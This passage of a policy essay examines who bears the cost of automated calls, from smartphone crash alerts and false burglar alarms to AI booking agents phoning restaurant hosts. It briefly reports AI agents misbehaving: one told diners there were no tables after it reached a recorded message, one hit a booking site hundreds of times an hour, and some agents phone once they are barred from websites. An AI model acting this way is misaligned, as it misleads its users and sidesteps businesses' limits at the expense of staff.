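Newer counts come from other places and mix several kinds of device. Accidental 911 calls in Oregon rose 40 percent in the year to July 2023, and a state official blamed the latest increase on an emergency feature in Android phones (Foden-Vencil, *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls*, 2023). Dispatchers in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, received more than 300 accidental alerts in one weekend that year (Route Fifty, *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls*, 2025). In late 2025, a deputy in Boise County, Idaho, said dispatchers there might get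 20 device calls a day in peak season, most of them false (Newser, *Smartwatch Calls 911 for Injured Hiker*, 2025). *In 2026, One-Third of Emergency Calls Will Be Made by Smart Devices* (Ostertag, 2026) repeats the forecast in its title, which covers real emergencies as well as false alarms.

In late December 2022, without waiting for Apple to act, the sheriff of Grand County, home of the Winter Park resort, told dispatchers to ignore crash alerts from the slopes if nobody was on the line. He reasoned that none had been real so far and that someone would usually see a badly hurt skier and call. Summit County kept checking every alert.

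### A private alarm with a public response

Police had faced a similar problem with burglar alarms for decades. When an alarm goes off, a monitoring company phones the owner and calls the police if nobody answers with the right code. *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2011), a guide funded by the US Department of Justice, puts the share of false alarms at 94 to 98 percent. Causes include pets, helium balloons and owners who type the wrong code. Each false alarm takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers. In 2002, police responded to about 36 million alarms at a cost of $1.8 billion, or $50 each.

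Alarm owners got protection, often with a discount on insurance, and the monitoring company got a fee of about $35 a month. Taxpayers paid for the police visits, though most of them had no alarm. Sampson acknowledges that burglar alarms deter burglars, but a good lock also deters them without sending an officer to the house.

Most cities responded with permits and fines, and Salt Lake City's old rules show why these did little. Owners got four free false alarms a year and paid $100 for each one after that, while each visit cost the police about $60. The fines did not match the cost of the visits until an owner's tenth false alarm of the year, when both totaled about $600. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, calculated that the city was subsidizing the average alarm owner by about $43 a year.

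Cities also need staff to collect fines. Sampson reports collection rates as low as 60 percent, and Dallas spent more than $650,000 in 2004 to run its program. False alarms often fell after a city passed such a law, then gradually rose again. Tougher laws worked better. Los Angeles roughly halved its alarm calls in 2005 after it raised fines and stopped responding to unverified alarms from anyone who had two false alarms in a year.

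### Salt Lake City sends a guard first

On December 1, 2000, Salt Lake City adopted verified response, which means police come to a burglar alarm only after someone has confirmed signs of a break-in. A private guard usually checks, for about $35 a visit. Police still answer panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off by hand. Fines for false calls now start at $50 for the first and reach $400 for the fifth.

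| Year | Police responses to alarms | Average time to reach the most urgent calls | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 10,542 | 10 min 3 s | 2,831 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 12 min 4 s | 2,169 |
| 2001 | 898 | 11 min 12 s | 2,209 |
| 2002 | 803 | 5 min 32 s | 2,512 |
| 2016 | 350 | 6 min 8 s | 1,727 |

Police responses to alarms fell by 90 percent in a year. According to Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response*, this freed 8,482 officer hours in the first year. The effect on other callers is less certain. Officers reached urgent calls 52 seconds sooner in 2001, and a larger improvement came a year later. Blackstone and colleagues think the department needed time to adjust, but they also mention that highways were widened in the same period.

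Results elsewhere depended on enforcement. Milwaukee cut its false alarms by 97 percent in two years. Broomfield, Colorado, cut them by 7 percent. A senior police official there told Blackstone and colleagues that the city rarely fined anyone and let officers answer alarms when they had time.

The 90 percent figure counts police visits, and guards still drove to an unknown number of false alarms. Private guards earn a little under half of what police officers do, so part of the saving comes from lower-paid workers doing the same work. Unlike in Dana's case, checking alarms is the guard's job, and the alarm's owner pays for the trip.

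### Did burglars notice?

The alarm industry's main objection is that burglars will take advantage if the police stop coming. Dallas had 18 percent more business burglaries in March 2006, the first month of its policy, than a year earlier, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Business Burglaries Up in Dallas Since Verified Response*. The policy didn't yet cover every business, and one month is very little evidence. The trade magazine SDM pointed out that the increase looks worse next to a drop of nearly 20 percent in home burglaries, which the policy didn't affect. Fremont, California, had 385 burglaries in four months under the new policy, up 6 percent from 364 in the same months a year before, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fremont, Calif.: No Spike in Burglaries after Verified Response*. That increase could easily be chance.

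Salt Lake City has the longest record. Burglaries there rose 16 percent in the two years after the change and later fell. Blackstone and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the policy by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of cities that didn't have the policy but together resembled Salt Lake City before it. They had alarm records from only nine such cities. In this comparison, the policy was associated with 87 percent fewer police responses to alarms and 26 percent fewer burglaries.

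The 26 percent burglary estimate is uncertain. Salt Lake City averaged about 2,070 burglaries a year from 2001 to 2016, only 4 percent below the figure for 2000. Most of the 26 percent comes from the model's estimate that burglaries would otherwise have risen to about 2,630 a year. Blackstone and colleagues say that their data can't establish causation and that the mix of comparison cities didn't closely match Salt Lake City's earlier record. One of those cities, Leawood, Kansas, had a larger gap in burglaries than Salt Lake City, though that gap also existed before 2001. The evidence gives reason to doubt that verified response led to a lasting surge in burglaries, but it is too weak to show that the policy reduced them.

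SIAC, an alarm industry coalition, has also attacked Sampson's guide as the work of a consultant who relied on data from 1993 to 2005. The data are old, but Salt Lake City's police still classed 99 percent of the alarms they answered in 2015 as false. SIAC's other point is that fewer than 18 of about 18,000 public safety agencies had adopted the policy. (Blackstone and colleagues count 33 communities in North America.)

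Blackstone and colleagues attribute the low number to how the gains and losses were spread. They roughly estimate that the change cost the average alarm owner about $103 a year and the average alarm company about $5,400, while everyone else gained about $9 each. Few people would go to a council meeting for a $9 gain, but the alarm companies took out a full-page newspaper advertisement against the plan.

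### Whether a restaurant could do the same

Verified response worked because police could identify the sender, count the calls and refuse to respond. The crash alerts suggest that the ability to refuse matters most. Summit County knew which phone had called and from where, and it had monthly totals to show Apple, but its dispatchers kept handling the alerts because they wouldn't ignore a possible emergency. Grand County's dispatchers got relief as soon as their sheriff allowed them to ignore the alerts.

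A restaurant can often identify the sender, at least by name, because Google's agents introduce themselves and a booking comes with the user's name and number. An alarm permit is more useful because it ties each alarm to an address that the city can bill. Dana can't check that a caller is Google's agent, and a contractor who phones for an agent may sound like any other customer. She would also need to reach the company, since Ms. Hale can't repair the software. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Sandy Springs’ new alarm ordinance sees first day*, police in Sandy Springs, Georgia, stopped answering unverified burglar alarms in 2019, and the city pressures alarm companies with steep fines.

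Faulty or pointless calls from AI agents are harder to count than false alarms. Police log every visit, and an officer who finds no sign of a break-in can record the alarm as false. The host could tally agents' calls on a sheet of paper by the phone, but could not classify many of them this way. A wrong date or a no-show is clearly a fault, while a price enquiry that leads nowhere might be ordinary shopping or the twelfth call of a pointless search, and the host can't tell which because the question is the same.

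Restaurants have more to lose by refusing agents than police had by refusing to respond to alarms. Alarm owners had no other police force to call, and the police lost no income by staying away. A restaurant that turns agents away may lose the booking to a competitor. It would also be refusing far more genuine requests. Salt Lake City's police found a real crime at 64 of 9,439 alarms in 2000, or one in 147. The hypothetical salon that earns $20 on a haircut would stop answering only if fewer than one call in 20 brought a booking. A citywide rule covering every restaurant would remove the fear of losing customers to a rival, but restaurants would still lose diners who gave up and stayed home.

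A restaurant could screen AI calls instead of refusing them. A recorded greeting might ask AI callers to try the online booking page first and put them through to Dana only for something the page can't handle, such as a wheelchair space or a birthday cake. The restaurant would keep the booking, and Dana would be spared the routine calls. This depends on the agent following the greeting, however. When Google's calling assistant reached a recorded message at one restaurant, it told diners there were no tables.

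## Rules, bans and contracts that decide who pays

A recorded greeting helps Dana only if the agent obeys it. Booking platforms, lawmakers, regulators, AI developers and unions have tried firmer measures. Most of these are less than two years old and hardly anyone has evaluated them, so we have to infer their effect on workers who answer the calls mainly from what the measures require.

### Keeping agents off the booking page

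The booking platform Resy banned bots after agents swarmed its restaurants, Faisal reported. In August 2026 it banned an entrepreneur whose agent had looked for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib in Manhattan "hundreds of times every hour of the day", according to Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*

The ban protects diners who book by hand, and it prevents some empty tables for restaurants and some lost tips for servers. It requires only that the company behind the agent stay away. But it may be hard to enforce. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for organizations that expect agents as customers, warns that an agent working in its user's own browser may look exactly like the user.

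For hosts, the main objection to banning agents from booking pages is that the agents can phone instead. Suppose a restaurant used to get 40 bookings a week from agents through Resy. If half of those customers give up and the other half have their agents call, the host spends an extra hour a week on bookings that used to take no staff time.

A New York State law signed in December 2024 forbids services from listing or selling a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant. Lawmakers were targeting people who book tables to resell them. An agent that books one table for its own user may fall outside the law.

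Other companies have closed their websites to agents. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customer accounts, and Delta stops them from booking tickets (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). United's terms require written permission for AI agents (Southern, 2026, *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). Williams Sonoma allows only its own agent, Olive, on its site (KQED, 2026, *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*). Meta argues that a business that turns away an agent turns away the customer behind it. If an agent barred from an airline's website phones the airline instead, the ban has moved work from the airline's computers to its phone staff.

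### Agreed channels

OpenTable instead made a deal with Meta and became one of Muse's partners in Britain. An agreed channel removes the need for a phone call because the agent can read the restaurant's free tables, opening hours and maximum party size on the platform and send back a booking.

The host also loses a chance to catch mistakes. On the phone, Dana heard both "Friday" and "December 12" and noticed that they didn't match. A booking page usually asks only for the date, so the agent would book Saturday, December 12, and Dana might not learn of the error until six people arrived on Friday.

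Restaurants can use AI agents of their own. HeyGuest, an AI concierge that answers guests for restaurants, can now see live availability on OpenTable and lets guests book, change or cancel (Restaurant Online, *HeyGuest partners with OpenTable*, 2026). Changes and cancellations cause many of the calls that follow a booking.

The objection to agreed channels is that they favor companies big enough to get an agreement. Fourteen British retail and travel companies joined the Muse launch, and Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) names Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet among them. Muse goes to a company's website if there is no app for it to connect to, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of the Guardian's report on British restaurants. A salon with no online booking has only its phone, so it either handles the calls that larger rivals have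 automated or loses the customer to a rival that an agent can book in seconds.

A small restaurant can get in by joining a platform like OpenTable, but platforms charge for their services. If a platform charged $1 a guest, Ms. Hale's party of six would cost the restaurant $6, while a three-minute call costs about $1 in wages. An owner might reasonably prefer the call, which the host would have to answer. Google has tried to include small firms by automatically enrolling merchants that use the shop software Shopify in its checkout for agents, Neely writes. This saves them from having to negotiate, but it also takes away their choice.

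### Going back to the phone, or refusing calls

Some restaurant owners would rather use less technology. Jeremy King, who owns Simpson's in the Strand in London, said he was open to new tools but would go back to working without them if they began to harm restaurants. Dave Strauss of Bouchon Racine said he would give up online booking if he could. One reason to sympathize with them, according to a concierge who books tables for celebrities, is that a restaurant knows nothing about a customer who books through an app and may never show up.

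At three minutes a call, 30 phone bookings a day take 90 minutes. Strauss answers the phone himself, so he would do the extra work his rule creates. In most restaurants, the owner would make the rule and a host would take the calls. A phone-only rule wouldn't keep agents away, since Muse can make calls.

Google's opt-out stops calls if the owner uses it or a host is willing to decide for the owner. But it covers only Google, so an owner who wants no AI calls has to repeat the request with each deployer. A shared register would let the owner opt out once. The US already has a national do-not-call list for telemarketing, but it doesn't cover business numbers. The best argument against a register is that it would block calls made for people who can't phone for themselves, along with calls for people who merely prefer not to.

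### Telling the host that it is a machine

Laws on disclosure differ in whom they protect, and most of them have someone other than Dana in mind.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it reach a restaurant host? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force for this purpose since August 2, 2026 | Providers must design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know it is AI, unless that is obvious | Yes, in the EU |
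| US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruling, February 2024 | Callers need prior consent to use an AI voice on home lines and mobile phones | Only if the restaurant's number is a mobile |
| Maine's 2025 chatbot law | A business must not let its chatbot pass for a human with consumers | No |
| Utah's AI disclosure law, as amended in 2025 | A business must admit to using AI if a consumer clearly asks | No |

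The two state laws are written for cases where a business uses the AI and the customer needs protection from it. In Dana's case, the customer brings the AI and the worker needs to know about it.

The European rule is broader because it protects any person who interacts with the system, including a worker on shift. The notice must come no later than the first interaction, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. So far the rule has had little effect on restaurant calls, since Google's agents phone only US businesses and Britain is outside the EU. It would also not cover a contractor who phones on an agent's behalf, because that caller is human.

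Weeks after a fake version of President Biden's voice phoned voters in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The law requires consent for calls using such voices to homes and mobile phones, but generally not for calls to ordinary business landlines. A hairdresser who takes bookings on her own mobile may therefore have a legal claim that a restaurant with a landline lacks. The company behind the AI agent could reply that publishing a number for bookings invites calls about bookings.

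A successful claim is worth at least $500 a call. Calabresi and Melamed would call this a liability rule, but that minimum is about 500 times what the call costs the salon, so it would stop useful calls as well as wasteful ones. The ruling has also carried less legal weight since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. To address the problem of access, the FCC proposed in August 2024 to let people with speech or hearing disabilities use artificial voices on calls without these restrictions.

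With disclosure, Dana no longer has to ask what she is talking to, but she still has to check the number and the calendar. Disclosure may also change how the call goes. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) had either people or a voice bot make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as experienced salespeople. When the bot said at the start what it was, purchases fell by almost 80 percent, and customers were curter. A restaurant has more reason to stay on the line with a diner than a customer has with a salesperson, but businesses did hang up on Muse once it identified itself. Hang-ups give the deployer a reason to hire human callers, who have nothing to disclose under these laws.

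Knowing that a caller is an AI doesn't prove whose AI it is. Loosemore suggests that organizations check an agent's digital signature, check that its user has allowed the specific action, set their own limits and then issue a receipt. A website can do all of this automatically. On the phone, the closest equivalent would be for deployers to publish the numbers they call from and send each booking with a code that the host could look up. Dana would then have one check to make instead of several.

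### What British regulators asked of Meta

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, talked to Meta for several weeks before Muse launched there on November 24, 2026. Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers, according to CMA (2026), which does not list the changes. The regulator wants companies to explain an agent's limits, let people control how much it does alone, and avoid surprises in their terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

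All of this protects Ms. Hale, and it could help Dana indirectly, because a company that has to answer to its users for a wrong booking has a reason to check the calendar before it dials. But even if the company refunds Ms. Hale's deposit, nobody compensates Dana for her phone call the next morning. The regulators have also set up a form for people to report their experience of using agents. Adding a page for businesses that agents phone would be cheap and might produce the first systematic complaints from people who answer those calls.

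Data protection law comes closer to protecting the worker who gets called. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. Business Quarter reads this as covering people who don't use Muse. An ICO report on agents also recognizes that when they fail, "the user of the system or third parties may experience loss or harm". A host's recorded voice is personal data, so a host in London could ask Meta what data it holds on them and request a copy. But this right concerns the recording, so a company could handle Dana's data perfectly and still phone her 30 times an evening.

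Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO, which could ask for counts of calls. Talking to a company before a launch is much quicker than passing a law, but a voluntary scheme depends on the company's goodwill. The ICO had secured changes to data practices from ten AI developers by October, and an official warned then that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

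The two regulators work with those for finance and communications in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Its October statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), names businesses as well as people in its title. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes a November letter in which the four regulators told ministers that not all companies had engaged with them early or openly. Loosemore noted that the regulators focus on harm to consumers, understandably given their duties, and urged the government to set out its own position on agents that deal with public services. Staff who answer the phones at a tax office or a council would be among those affected.

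### New York City's route to a person

On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules against customer service "doom loops", in which an automated system keeps sending people in circles without helping them. Chatbots Behaving Badly, a site about failures of automated service, describes the proposal in detail. The rules cover a company's own systems, including old phone menus. They therefore matter to workers who take over from an employer's agent, but not to Dana when Ms. Hale's agent calls.

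A business would have to say at the start that the customer is dealing with a machine. It should also offer a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in line for a person and gives an estimated wait. A business with no route to human help would be presumed to be breaking the rules, though it could try to rebut this. If nobody is free, the business may instead offer one of seven alternatives, such as an email address, a contact form or a promise to call back by a stated time. One anonymous commenter, who had spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's phone system just to leave a message, wanted only a voicemail inbox.

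Letting customers press 0 to reach a person could give workers more calls but a better mix of easy and hard ones. If 20 of the 50 customers whose easy calls the bank's bot settled pressed 0 instead, workers would take 20 more calls, all of them easy.

| | Bot, no shortcut | Bot with "Press 0" |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that reach workers | 50 | 70 |
| Share of those calls that are hard | 80% | 57% |
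| Total minutes of work | 430 | 490 |
| Hard calls in eight hours on the phone | 45 | 39 |

The bank needs 14 percent more staff time, and each worker gets six fewer hard calls a day. The bank would not need the extra time if customers with hard problems also reached a person sooner and their calls were a minute and a half shorter as a result. Taobao's results make some saving plausible, since early takeovers there added much less time than emotional escalations did. But if the bank hires nobody, the same workers must fit 60 more minutes of calls into the day.

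Extra work can benefit the people who do it. The Communications Workers of America supports a US Senate bill, introduced in 2025, that would let customers ask for a human in the United States, because more transfers mean more jobs for its members. Spain's customer-service law of December 2025 goes further than New York's proposal. It gives large companies a year to start answering 95 percent of requests for a person within three minutes on average. This limit in effect requires companies to have enough staff, though managers could also try to meet it by rushing calls.

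New York's proposal would also require businesses to count, at least once a year, how many conversations ended without a transfer and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count helps interpret the first, because customers who give up and customers whose problems are solved both leave without reaching a person. If call-center staff could see the figures, a rise in repeat contacts would give them evidence that a bot was passing problems on to them. The logs would distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only joined a line or got an alternative, but they wouldn't record whether the worker fixed the problem or how long it took.

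The rule might also make it easier for other people's agents to reach a person, because a phone menu can't readily distinguish an agent pressing 0 from a customer pressing 0. An agent that used to spend ten minutes in a pharmacy's menu could reach the pharmacist within one minute.

### Whom the agent has to consider

The best-known legislative idea for how AI agents should behave comes from US Senator Mark Warner, who wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a duty for them to act like fiduciaries, who are legally bound to put a client's interests first (CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*). The registry could help a salon worker verify a caller, but the agent would owe its duty to the client, not to her. A perfectly loyal agent would phone a twelfth salon for a slim chance of saving its client a quarter.

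Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave toward the people it acts for, called principals, and toward others in a conversation. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also lists refusing to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional. An agent that followed it should admit to being an AI when Dana asked and could offer to call back when she sounded busy, but it wouldn't have to argue for Saturday just because that day suited the restaurant.

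In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which instructions normally show most clearly. The other four are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A worker who gets a call from an agent gives it no instructions, so her protection would have to come mainly from the other four values.

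Either document could make individual calls more pleasant, but volume is the harder problem. One polite three-minute call does almost no harm, so an agent that weighs that harm against the benefit to its user will nearly always place the call. The salons lose money on the total number of calls, which no single agent can track, so the deployer would have to set any limit. Neither document binds Google or Meta, and a company can rewrite its own document whenever it likes.

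### Clauses for the workers who take over

Union agreements are the only instrument here written for workers. They bind the employer, so they cover workers who take over from the employer's agent but not workers like Dana, who receive calls from agents.

Some rules give workers a say before their employer introduces AI. Australian workplace agreements must include a term that requires the employer to consult employees about major changes. A union can enforce this term but can't use it to veto a voice bot. A dispute before the Fair Work Commission preceded the Commonwealth Bank's decision to withdraw its 45 job cuts. German law is stronger because a works council, the elected body that represents employees in a company, must agree before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. This covers most AI tools that transcribe or score calls.

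*Negotiating Limits on Algorithmic Management in Digitalised Services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) compares telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway, where worker representatives used their bargaining rights and data protection law to limit how managers could use monitoring tools on call-center staff. These case studies, from countries with strong unions, show that such limits are possible, but they did not measure the effect on workers' fatigue. Employers object that consultation delays tools workers would like, such as the transcript that staff at the power company in China could scroll back through.

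Other clauses compensate people who lose their jobs. The contracts the Culinary Workers Union won from Las Vegas casino companies in 2023 promise workers $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. A housekeeper or server with 20 years of service would get $40,000. Someone who keeps the job but spends the day on harder conversations gets nothing from that clause.

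Extra pay for escalations would compensate workers directly for harder conversations. In the Taobao example, which assumes a fee of $1 per chat, paying $1.50 for an emotional escalation would keep pay per minute the same. Taobao's 972 emotional escalations would then have cost an extra $486, about 4 percent of the fees for all the chats the agent started. An employer could easily bear that expense but might worry that the higher fee gives workers a reason to wait until a customer gets angry before stepping in. Paying $1.50 for early takeovers too would remove that reason and bring the total extra cost to about $1,200, or 10 percent.

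Hourly workers need different contract wording, because their pay doesn't fall when calls get longer. Their clause could require the employer to recalculate targets whenever the mix of calls changes. Workers who have to use an AI assistant could also bargain for protection from discipline when they follow its advice in good faith. Some union members in the United States said they lacked this protection. Nobody seems to have tested whether clauses like these reduce stress or resignations. A call center could find out within a few months by introducing new targets in half its teams first.
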